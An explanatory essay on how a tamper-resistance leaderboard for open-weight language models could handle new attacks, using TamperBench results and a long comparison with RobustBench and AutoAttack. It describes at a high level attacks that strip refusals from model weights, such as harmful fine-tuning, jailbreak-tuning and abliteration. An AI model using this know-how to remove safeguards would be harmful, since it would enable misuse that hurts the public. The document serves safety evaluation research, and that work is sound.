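# Updating a tamper-resistance leaderboard when new attacks appear: versions, re-scoring and cost

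## What a tamper-resistance score measures, and why it goes out of date

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. They can also change its weights to suit their own purposes, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

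As one safeguard, developers usually train a model before release to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. The developer of a closed model can also add filters, monitor use and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because the refusals are trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can edit them.

The editing can be very effective. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 on its counter-terrorism safety benchmark. It then tested a copy altered by "abliteration", a procedure that finds and cancels the internal pattern a model uses to recognize harmful requests. The copy scored around 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

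A tampering attack changes a model's weights or internal representations to try to remove its safeguards. Abliteration is one example. The talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* divides these attacks into two kinds. Weight-space attacks alter the weights, mostly by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Latent-space attacks alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

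In this field, a defense is a training method meant to make safeguards survive tampering. A well-known example is TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), which simulates an attacker during safety training and adjusts the model so that its refusals outlast the simulated attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, claims that the safeguards hold even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but later work disputes this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, current defenses can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

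A tamper-resistance leaderboard would rank open-weight models by how well their safeguards withstand tampering. Researchers cannot observe this resistance directly, so they can only attack a model in the ways they know and record how badly it fails.

### How TamperBench arrives at a number

The most developed procedure for this is *TamperBench*, an open-source framework. The accompanying study tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI security, presented the study at the KDD conference in 2026.

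The procedure begins with two measurements of the untouched model. The team measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automated judge. A refusal scores zero, and an answer that complies scores closer to one the more specific and convincing it is. The team measures utility, meaning general ability, with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects and ten options per question.

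Two of the nine attacks are plain harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. One updates every parameter, and the other, LoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters. A multilingual attack uses harmful examples in French. Three more attacks are types of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples also carry a fixed framing, so the model learns to comply whenever a request uses that framing. Another two train only on harmless text, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. The ninth, the embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes the numerical form of the prompt while the model runs.

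For eight of the nine attacks, the team runs a sweep of 40 trials against each model. In each trial, they run the attack with one set of hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as its length), then measure harmfulness and utility again. A search program called Optuna uses the results so far to propose settings that seem likely to increase harmfulness. The embedding attack gets no sweep because a single run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Instead, the team uses settings that an earlier paper found effective.

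Finally, the team discards every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value and selects the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness. Under this rule, called the utility constraint, a model that answered 50% of the questions correctly before the attack must still answer at least 45% correctly afterwards. The constraint matters because an attacker who wants competent help with something dangerous has little use for a badly degraded model. When the team dropped it and maximized harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

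Optuna maximizes harmfulness alone, and the filter applies only after the search. Some of the 40 trials therefore test settings that the filter later rejects, and the selected setting may score lower on harmfulness than the best one that would have passed.

### The worst-case score, and what a new attack does to it

The procedure leaves one number for each pairing of a model and an attack. The largest of these numbers is the model's worst-case score. Let $S$ be the attack suite, meaning the attacks together with their settings and search budgets. Let $H(m,a,t)$ be the harmfulness of model $m$ after trial $t$ of attack $a$, let $U(m,a,t)$ be its utility after that trial, and let $U_0(m)$ be its utility before any attack. Then

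$$W_S(m)=\max_{a\in S}\;\max_{t\in V_a(m)} H(m,a,t),\qquad V_a(m)=\{\,t: U(m,a,t)\ge 0.9\,U_0(m)\,\}.$$

$V_a(m)$ is just the set of trials that meet the utility constraint. Lower scores are better for the defense.

Now suppose that someone publishes a new attack $b$ and the maintainers add it to the suite. They keep all the old results, and they leave the model, the judge and the utility test as they were. Write $h_b(m)$ for the harmfulness of the best valid trial of $b$. The new score is

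$$W_{S\cup\{b\}}(m)=\max\big(W_S(m),\,h_b(m)\big)\;\ge\;W_S(m).$$

So the score can only rise or stay the same. If every trial of $b$ destroys the model's utility, $b$ leaves the score unchanged. The same reasoning applies to extra trials of an attack already in the suite.

The conditions in that argument are easy to break. If the maintainers discard the old results and rerun the old attacks, the luckiest trial may not come up again, and the score can drop with no change in the model. A new judge can change every score at once. TamperBench scored the same tampered models with two versions of the StrongREJECT judge, one that prompts a general-purpose model with a rubric and one that uses a small model fine-tuned for the job. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an undefended model, averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks with the first judge and 0.76 with the second. A copy defended with a method called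 CRL also averaged 0.85 with the first judge, but 0.70 with the second, which put it ahead of the undefended model.

An average over the suite has no such one-way property. If $A$ is a model's mean harmfulness over $k$ attacks, then adding attack $b$ gives

$$A' = A+\frac{h_b-A}{k+1},$$

which is higher than $A$ when the new attack is stronger than the old average and lower when it is weaker. Take the six malicious fine-tuning attacks in TamperBench. Averaged over the 21 models, they reach 0.84, 0.82, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.76, for a mean of about 0.80. Add an imaginary seventh attack that reaches 0.50 and the mean drops to 0.75. The models would look safer, although an attacker would have lost nothing and gained one more option. A seventh attack at 0.95 would lift the mean to 0.82.

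An average also depends on the mix of attacks. CRL reduced the mean damage from harmless fine-tuning to 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but made no difference to the malicious average with the rubric judge. A suite with more harmless attacks would therefore make CRL look better in an overall average. The average contains information that the maximum leaves out, for instance about how many different attacks work. But it is a bad guide to what a determined attacker can achieve, because such an attacker will use whichever attack works best.

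### Why every score is a lower bound

A worst-case score of 0.80 means that someone has already made the model that harmful while keeping most of its ability. A better attack, or the same attack with a bigger budget, might score higher. The score is therefore a lower bound on the harmfulness that this judge would assign to the worst usable version of the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about testing with prompts, where the bad behavior that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior. Tampering attacks raise that lower bound but don't establish an upper bound.

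(Strictly, even the lower bound is a little soft. The maximum of 40 noisy measurements tends to pick out a trial whose measurement came out high by chance, so a repeat of the winning trial might score slightly lower. A fresh evaluation of the winner would deal with most of this.)

TamperBench gives some idea of how far below the truth a score can be. It tuned a defense called Booster to resist a weakened version of LoRA fine-tuning, with a cap on the length of training and only 2% harmful examples in the data. On Qwen3-8B, the weakened attack reached 0.56 without the defense and 0.07 with it. A leaderboard with no stronger attack in its suite would have listed the defended model as nearly tamper-proof. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, however, every defended model in the experiment reached 0.82 or more.

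Booster's developers designed it for a weaker attacker, and the team tuned it against the same attack it then resisted, so some gap was to be expected. The gap is still strikingly large, and it came from changing the strength of one attack in one family. Smaller changes to the budget also matter. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team gave the LoRA attack nearly fifty times as many harmful examples, and the score in the best trials rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Letting the search choose among more optimizers brought no gain.

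Other kinds of attack can expose weaknesses that no amount of fine-tuning would. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to withstand harmful fine-tuning were still brittle under methods that need less compute and no training, including one that suppresses refusal in the model's internal representations. A tamper-resistance score is close to meaningless without the name of its attack suite, and even with the name, it covers only the attacks that people had thought to run by a certain date.

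### Twenty-one models near the ceiling

The main result of the KDD study is that all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents this as a finding about leading models, but the 21 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two larger models did no better in preliminary runs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

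This result is a problem for a leaderboard because it leaves little room between entries. The scale stops at 1, so all 21 worst-case scores lie within 0.26 of one another. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters score between 0.86 and 0.90. One new attack that suits some of these models slightly better than others could reorder the whole group, and readers would learn very little from the new order about which model is safer to release.

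Some of the lower scores also reflect weaker capability rather than greater resistance to tampering. The smallest Qwen3 base model averages 0.76 over the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. After tampering, the two refuse at almost the same rate, but the smaller model's harmful answers are less specific and less convincing. A released checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with the TAR defense had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the larger differences in the study. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The utility constraint doesn't catch this because it compares each model with its own starting point, so a leaderboard would need to show starting utility next to the score.

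The study's conclusion about defenses also changed between versions. The abstract of the first version named Triplet as a leading defense, whereas the KDD version concludes that current defenses largely fail.

### The missing leaderboard

There appears to be no public tamper-resistance leaderboard with a written update policy. TamperBench comes closest. Its code lets researchers plug in new attacks, defenses and evaluations, and its developers invite contributions. But adding an attack to the code does not change any published score until somebody runs it against the models already scored, and the project appears to have no public rule about who does that or when.

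At least one other ranking exists, in *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), which orders eleven open-weight models by a quite different metric. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, tested it every 100 steps, multiplied a safety score by a capability score at each point and took the area under the resulting curve. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first. The Llama model with the TAR defense came last, because multiplying the two scores heavily penalizes lost capability. The ranking is a table in a workshop paper, which gives no plan for updating it.

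Other kinds of public safety ranking have begun to appear. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a leaderboard for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards without touching its weights. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that it ranks models by what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The price was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two strongest of the four models tested. This leaderboard does have a written policy, and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), promises periodic revisions of the method and rolling updates as new models come out. The hard part is testing the older models again after a revision, and the policy leaves open whether FAR.AI will do that.

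The security company Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. Those listed in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cover topics such as prompt injection and cheating on tasks, but not weight tampering. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points to capability leaderboards as a contrast, because their maintainers post new results within hours of a model's release. It asks for tests of resistance to abliteration before developers publish weights.

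Whoever builds a tamper-resistance leaderboard will have to decide what happens when a stronger attack comes out, and there are four main views. Some would freeze the attack suite at publication so that scores stay comparable over time. Others would list the worst valid result anyone has found for each model, by any method. A third group would use numbered releases, changing the suite only at announced points and re-running every entry each time. Some researchers distrust standard suites altogether, because a defense can withstand all the familiar attacks and still fail against the first one designed against it.

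## The case for a frozen attack suite

Without a shared test, developers choose which attacks to test their own defenses against. *TamperBench* checked which of six common safety and ability benchmarks had been used by the developers of four defenses, including TAR. Two had used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but no two had used the same safety benchmark, so their published results could not show which safeguards were strongest. Published results also tend to overstate how well defenses work. According to a review that *TamperBench* cites, defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best safeguards last several hundred.

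With a frozen suite, developers no longer make that choice. The maintainers publish the attacks with all their settings and search budgets, and then don't change them. Scores from 2026 and 2029 come from the same test, so a difference between them reflects the models, plus some noise. Developers can run the suite themselves before submitting. Each new entry needs one run, with no re-scoring of old entries. Maintainers also can't move entries up or down by choosing which attack to add, which matters when scores are as close together as those in the KDD study.

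The best evidence that this can work comes from image classifiers, and from a suite called AutoAttack that dates from 2020.

### How AutoAttack works

An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes to the pixels that a person would barely notice. The usual test of resistance to this uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker move each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a classifier $f$ and test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

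$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i:\ f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\},\qquad \varepsilon=8/255,$$

the share of images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change $\delta$ the attacker makes. Higher is better for the defense, the reverse of a harmfulness score. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the images and count the survivors, which gives an upper bound.

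The standard attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls them back if they leave the permitted range. The user has to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes a weak classifier look strong. Croce and Hein (2020) replaced that choice with a rule in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Auto-PGD starts with a step as wide as the whole permitted range and checks its progress at preset points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the error, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It does the same if the step size didn't change at the last check and the best result hasn't improved since. The only remaining setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes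 at 100.

Croce and Hein also found a fault in the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the classifier's raw outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the classifier's decisions. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio,

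$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{b-a}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $a$ is the raw output for the correct class, $b$ is the highest raw output for any other class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest outputs overall. A constant that multiplies every output cancels out.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy loss and once with a version of the difference of logits ratio that targets nine wrong classes in turn. It adds two older attacks. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

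Variety matters because each attack fails badly on some classifier. On one, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. On another, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89% with cross-entropy but reduced it to zero with the new ratio.

### What one fixed test did to the published results

Croce and Hein ran the suite with the same settings on 49 classifiers from recent defense papers. All but one scored lower than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had used an evaluation that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD.

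AutoAttack changed the ranking as much as the scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at the limit of 8/255, four of the five with the highest published figures scored below 37% under AutoAttack. All four then ranked behind a 2018 model that had a published figure of only 47% and scored 44% under AutoAttack. Researchers who relied on the published figures would have built on the wrong ideas.

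This is the strongest argument for a common test, though it supports freezing that test less directly. The benefits of freezing came later, when AutoAttack became the standard evaluation on the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes. Anyone can score a model with a single command. The maintainers then repeat the evaluation, and they mark a self-reported score as unverified until the developers share a checkpoint. Scores barely vary between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.018 percentage points for each of four models tested with four random seeds. A run took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor. Developers can therefore budget for an evaluation in advance, and a false claim would be easy to spot.

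Scores also keep their meaning for years. In the table that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, one model from 2019 still has the 59.53% that Croce and Hein measured in 2020. The top entry, from 2024, has 73.71%. Readers can see a gain of about 14 points without anybody running the older model again, although some of that gain may come from developers tuning their defenses to a suite they know. (RobustBench isn't a pure case of freezing. It also lists better outside results in a second column, and its maintainers have said when they would replace AutoAttack.)

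A frozen suite has to include the data preparation and software versions as well as the attacks. In May 2022 the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from a related leaderboard, which uses photographs with simulated damage such as fog, and the top two entries swapped places.

Even with a frozen suite, whoever selects the attacks has a lot of influence over the ranking. Croce, Hein and close collaborators wrote all four attacks in AutoAttack, and several of them run RobustBench. Hein also co-authored the model that came first among the five CIFAR-10 models that the 2020 re-evaluation tested against changes of limited total size. Nothing suggests that these overlapping roles influenced the choice of attacks, and in a small field the same people often write both attacks and defenses. Freezing confines the organizers' influence to one public decision, which they make before later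 entrants have built anything.

### Limiting the entries so that one suite is enough

A fixed suite is only informative if it works about equally well on every entry. Otherwise the ranking partly measures how well the attacks happen to suit each model. Croce and colleagues dealt with this by restricting which models may enter.

A classifier must have useful gradients, meaning that small changes to the input generally change the output. Rounding the input to a few coarse levels can make the gradient zero almost everywhere. This disables most of AutoAttack but doesn't make the model much harder to fool. Researchers can get around the rounding, but they have to design the workaround for each model. The classifier must also give the same output every time for the same input, because randomness makes the attack's gradient estimates noisy and robust accuracy harder to define. And it must not solve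 an optimization problem each time it labels an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

Randomness makes an attack suite harder to freeze, as the 2020 re-evaluation illustrates. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models, and all nine scored lower than reported. For these tests, they averaged 20 gradient computations for each step, shortened Square Attack and dropped FAB. They went back to the ordinary versions for some of the models because the randomness had little effect. These were sensible expert decisions, but a frozen suite is supposed to make decisions about particular models unnecessary.

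The restrictions could steer researchers away from the kinds of defense they exclude. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for those defenses appear. The restrictions also don't catch every problem. One model satisfied all three and scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 7.4% when the maintainers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

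### What a frozen suite for tampering would have to fix

Weight tampering is harder to standardize because the attacker's options have no natural boundary. In the image test, the classifier stays the same and each pixel can change only slightly, so the true robust accuracy is a definite number, even though nobody can compute it. An attacker who tampers with weights runs a training job and chooses the data, the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights), the learning rate and the duration.

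TamperBench limits the damage to the model's utility, but it doesn't limit the attacker's effort. Without that limit, the worst case is trivial, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a capable model from scratch, and no safeguard in the original weights would survive that. So a frozen tampering suite needs a limit on effort that serves the same purpose as $\varepsilon$ for images, such as a maximum number of harmful examples and GPU-hours. A score would then estimate the most harm an attacker could get out of the model within that limit.

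The maintainers would also have to decide what "the same attack" means. They could fix every hyperparameter, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But a learning rate that removes the refusals from one model may barely affect a second and ruin a third, so the ranking would depend on which models the settings suited. They could instead fix the search, with the same data, ranges of settings and 40 trials for every model, and let the chosen settings differ between models.

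I think the second option is closer to the spirit of AutoAttack, because Auto-PGD fixes the rule for choosing step sizes rather than the step sizes themselves. But Auto-PGD adapts between iterations, each of which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, whereas TamperBench's search adapts only after a complete trial. Eight swept attacks with 40 trials each come to 320 trials per model. Developers can still score their own models, because one script runs the whole evaluation from a checkpoint and a list of attacks, but this takes much more compute than one run of AutoAttack.

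RobustBench's entry rules don't transfer directly either. Its rules against random behavior and optimization loops matter little for open-weight language models, because an attacker who has the weights can usually delete the code that adds them. The rule about useful gradients has a rough counterpart, since the maintainers could require each entry to remain trainable on harmless tasks. Otherwise, a defense might make the weights hard to train at ordinary settings, so that every attack in the suite stalls but an attacker with an unusual optimizer succeeds. Most people who download open weights also want to be able to train them. But the requirement would exclude any defense that works by blocking fine-tuning in general, and some developers would reasonably object.

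Two other restrictions seem easier to defend. The leaderboard could require a minimum level of ability from the unattacked model, which would exclude entries as weak as the TAR checkpoint. It could also admit only models whose safeguard is refusal. Some developers instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which requires different attacks and a different measure of success.

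### The objection that the standard setting is unrealistic

A frozen attack suite may lock in an unsuitable test. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued that AutoAttack at the limit of 8/255 is "unrealistically strong". They said it changes images so heavily that a simple detector would stop nearly all of its attacks in practice. They built such a detector from an off-the-shelf classifier and a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different fineness. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed.

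On CIFAR-10, with a detector that saw only the images, this combined rate was 0% for AutoAttack, 53% for DeepFool and 43% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The last two are older methods that look for very small changes. Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on tiny photographs carry over to larger ones. On lower-resolution versions of ImageNet, a much bigger collection, AutoAttack's combined rate was 11% at 32 pixels across and 4% at 64, while DeepFool's stayed near 50%.

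The experiment shows that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who has to get past this kind of detector, but I don't think it shows much about the ranking. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, though a real attacker who knew about it would. The target was also an ordinary network with no robust training, so the experiment doesn't compare defended models.

The more general reply is that a benchmark may set its threat model by convention. Croce and colleagues took their limits on how much an image can change from earlier papers, which chose them so that the image's correct label stays the same. They describe resistance to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient" and say that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Such a convention is enough for comparing training methods, as long as nobody reads the result as a forecast about real attacks.

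The complaint about detection mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, because attackers run them on their own hardware without a filter. But conventions still matter, and *TamperBench*'s limit of a 10% loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy is as much a convention as 8/255. When *TamperBench* relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two of the Qwen3 models. Because the increases were uneven, a leaderboard that froze the limit at 20% might well have ranked some models differently.

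### What a frozen score can claim

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack. If a frozen suite breaks a model, no later discovery will change the fact that the model is breakable, but a model that survives has only been shown to resist those attacks at that budget.

The comparison between two survivors is weaker than it looks, because the suite may come close to the true worst case for one model and fall well short of it for the other. Nor does it extend to threats outside the suite. The RobustBench documentation has a nice example, in which Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 heavily fogged photographs. The undefended model gets 74% of them right and the three robust models between 22% and 39%, although AutoAttack reduces the undefended model to zero. (Averaged over many kinds of image damage, robust training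 does help.)

A frozen tampering leaderboard could therefore show that one model reached a harmfulness of 0.60 and another reached 0.80 under the same attacks, budget and limit on lost ability. That helps in choosing between two defenses. It would not establish a security level, which would be a claim about every attacker with that budget, including those using methods nobody had thought of when the suite was frozen.

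## The case for recording the worst result anyone has found

Sooner or later, somebody will publish an attack that a frozen suite doesn't include. Suppose the suite gives a model a harmfulness score of 0.60, and a year later an outside researcher releases a recipe that raises the same checkpoint's score to 0.85 with its general ability intact. Under a strict freeze, the leaderboard still shows 0.60. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can now follow the recipe, so 0.60 applies only to attackers who don't know about it.

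On the second view, the leaderboard should show 0.85. A safeguard is only as strong as its weakest known point, because the attacker chooses where to attack. This matters especially for open weights, which nobody can recall after release. If $W_S(m)$ is a model's worst-case score on the standard suite and $h_1(m),\dots,h_k(m)$ are valid outside results for the same checkpoint, its best-known score is

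$$B(m)=\max\big(W_S(m),\,h_1(m),\dots,h_k(m)\big).$$

Like the worst-case score, the worst result anyone has found can only rise as results come in. Unlike that score, it may come from an outside researcher who attacked only one model. The maintainers then check that one result and change one number, so updates are quick and take little of their compute. The main weakness of this approach is that two neighboring entries may have faced very different attacks.

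RobustBench has worked this way for about five years, so its tables show how much outside results change the scores. The scores are robust accuracies, so the worst result is the lowest one.

### Two columns and a flag

RobustBench gives each classifier two scores. The first is its accuracy under AutoAttack. The second, "best known robust accuracy", is the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack or any other evaluation on record, and it decides the rank. It is called "best" because true robust accuracy can't be higher than the result of any valid attack, so the lowest result is the closest estimate available. When another attack gives a lower figure than AutoAttack, a short note under the entry usually names it. Anyone can submit such a result through a template in the project's code repository.

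The maintainers particularly want results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one specific defense. RobustBench describes adaptive attacks and AutoAttack as "complementary to each other". Around the end of 2020, RobustBench had a single column for robust accuracy, which showed the developers' own figure for five of the CIFAR-10 entries because it was slightly lower than AutoAttack's. At the time, the site claimed that one could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks". Croce and colleagues have since changed this to "mostly without adaptive attacks" in the current documentation.

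The 2020 entry for k-Winners-Take-All, a classifier that passes on only the strongest activations in each layer, shows why the qualification was needed. Extra restarts of Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, though its developers had reported 52.4%. Croce and colleagues tried the restarts because Square Attack had already lowered the accuracy by over ten points more than the gradient-based attacks had. An attack with less information shouldn't do that much better, so the gradients used by the other attacks were probably unreliable.

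When AutoAttack warns of such a case, the leaderboard shows a flag beside the entry. The maintainers run adaptive attacks on flagged entries and ask others to do the same.

### What changes in the CIFAR-10 ranking

The April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, has 99 entries. The two columns differ for 16 of them. Sorting the table by the AutoAttack column instead of the best-known column changes the rank of 18 entries. The four largest differences are these:

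| Entry | AutoAttack score | Rank by AutoAttack | Best-known score | Rank by best-known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (larger model) | 75.28% | 1 | 73.10% | 2 |
| MeanSparse (smaller model) | 72.08% | 3 | 68.94% | 7 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 5 | 64.20% | 16 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 94 | 7.40% | 94 |

Every entry in the top 16 changes rank, though 13 of them only move up a place or two as the other three fall. The entries in 22nd and 23rd place swap, and the order is unchanged from 24th place down. The k-Winners-Take-All classifier loses 11 points without changing rank because the entries directly above and below it are far away, at 29.35% and 1.35%.

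For 12 of the 16 entries, the lower figure comes from the developers' own evaluation. Eleven of these are models from three papers, whose developers combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted. That lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. An adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered the score of the twelfth, MixedNUTS, by 0.37 points.

The four entries in the table lost between 2 and 11 points, and in each case the successful attack accounted for something unusual about the model. MeanSparse adds a component to a trained classifier to suppress small variations in its internal features around their average. Where the component flattens these variations, it can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. The attack that lowered the MeanSparse scores used backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real component to compute the classifier's output but substitutes a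 smoother function to compute the gradient.

Stable Neural ODE takes an existing robust classifier and adds a block that solves a differential equation. The additional attack bypassed this block by running Auto-PGD on the original classifier and then testing the altered images on the new one. Many of the images also fooled the new classifier, and together with AutoAttack they lowered its score by 7 points.

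The flag marks Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, but neither of the MeanSparse entries. It only compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks in the same suite, so it misses a defense that weakens all of them by similar amounts. Another 32 entries, mostly older and lower-ranked models, have "Unknown" in place of a flag. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence that a score is accurate, and somebody still has to try an attack designed for the model.

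### When an apparent gain is really a loss

MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE each modify a classifier that is also on the leaderboard, so the table can show whether the modification helped, but its two columns support opposite conclusions. The differences below are in percentage points. The last row comes from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

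| Modified model | Change from original, by AutoAttack | Change from original, by best-known score |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (larger model) | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse (smaller model) | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| Stable Neural ODE | +4.70 | −2.36 |
| MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 | +2.11 | −0.41 |

All four modifications raise the classifier's AutoAttack score but lower its best-known score. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, but its best-known score is 42.25%, so it loses first place to the model it modifies, which has 42.66%. A leaderboard with only the AutoAttack column would have ranked MeanSparse first in both tables, and other researchers would presumably have started adding it to their own models.

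In these cases, it is reasonably fair to compare a model that has faced a special attack with one that hasn't, because the special attacks reduce to ordinary ones on the original classifiers. Without the MeanSparse component, there is nothing to approximate and the attack is just Auto-PGD, which the original classifier had already faced as part of AutoAttack. The same goes for the images that fooled Stable Neural ODE.

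The smaller deficits, of 0.41 and 0.61 points, are enough to remove the apparent gains from MeanSparse. They don't prove that it does harm, since a better attack might also lower the original models' scores. The MeanSparse case is the best evidence for a best-known column, and it concerns what researchers most often use a leaderboard for, which is finding out which ideas work.

### Robustness mixed with scrutiny

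The main objection is that a best-known score also depends on how hard people have tried. Let $R(f)$ be the true robust accuracy of classifier $f$, and let $g(f)\ge 0$ be the amount by which the attacks so far overestimate it. The best-known score is $R(f)+g(f)$, so for two classifiers $f$ and $f'$ the difference on the leaderboard is

$$\big(R(f)-R(f')\big)+\big(g(f)-g(f')\big).$$

The first bracket is what readers want to know. The second depends partly on who happened to attack which model. More attacks on $f$ can only shrink $g(f)$, which makes that entry's score more accurate, but they can make the comparison between the two entries less accurate. Suppose both classifiers have a true robust accuracy of 60% and AutoAttack gives both 62%. The leaderboard correctly shows a tie. If someone then attacks only the first classifier thoroughly and gets it down to 60%, its score is exactly right,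 but the leaderboard wrongly ranks it below the second.

Something like this has probably happened in 22nd and 23rd place on CIFAR-10. By AutoAttack, a 2020 model from one of the three papers that used MultiTargeted has 62.80% and a later rival has 62.79%. The developers' extra attack reduced the 2020 model to 62.76%, so it fell behind. The rival shows no such extra test. A further loss of more than 0.03 points would put the rival back in 23rd place, and seven of the 11 models tested with MultiTargeted lost more than that. In effect, the developers of the 2020 model lost a place by testing their own work more thoroughly. (The stakes are tiny. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.04 points is four photographs.)

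CIFAR-100 provides an example of an outside attack that reached only some of the entries. The nine wrong classes that AutoAttack targets are the ones that the classifier already rates highest. With 100 classes, those may not be the nine easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, chose the targets differently. If $F_\ell$ is the classifier's output for its current answer and $F_j$ its output for class $j$, they rank the wrong classes by

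$$\frac{F_\ell-F_j}{\|\nabla F_\ell-\nabla F_j\|}$$

and attack the nine with the smallest values. The numerator measures how far class $j$ is behind, and the denominator how fast a change to the image can close the gap. For a linear classifier, the smallest ratio identifies the class that takes the smallest change to reach. Real networks aren't linear, but they seem to be close enough to it over such short distances for the ranking to be useful. On one image from ImageNet, the attack succeeded with the class that the classifier had rated 52nd.

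Melamed and colleagues tested their attack on four CIFAR-100 models. It lowered three of the scores by 0.01 to 0.07 points and left the fourth unchanged. RobustBench credits the attack for the lower scores of two models. One of them is in fifth place, and its lead over the sixth-placed model shrank from 0.11 to 0.05 points. The attack was not tried on the sixth-placed model, so some of the lost lead may just reflect which models were attacked.

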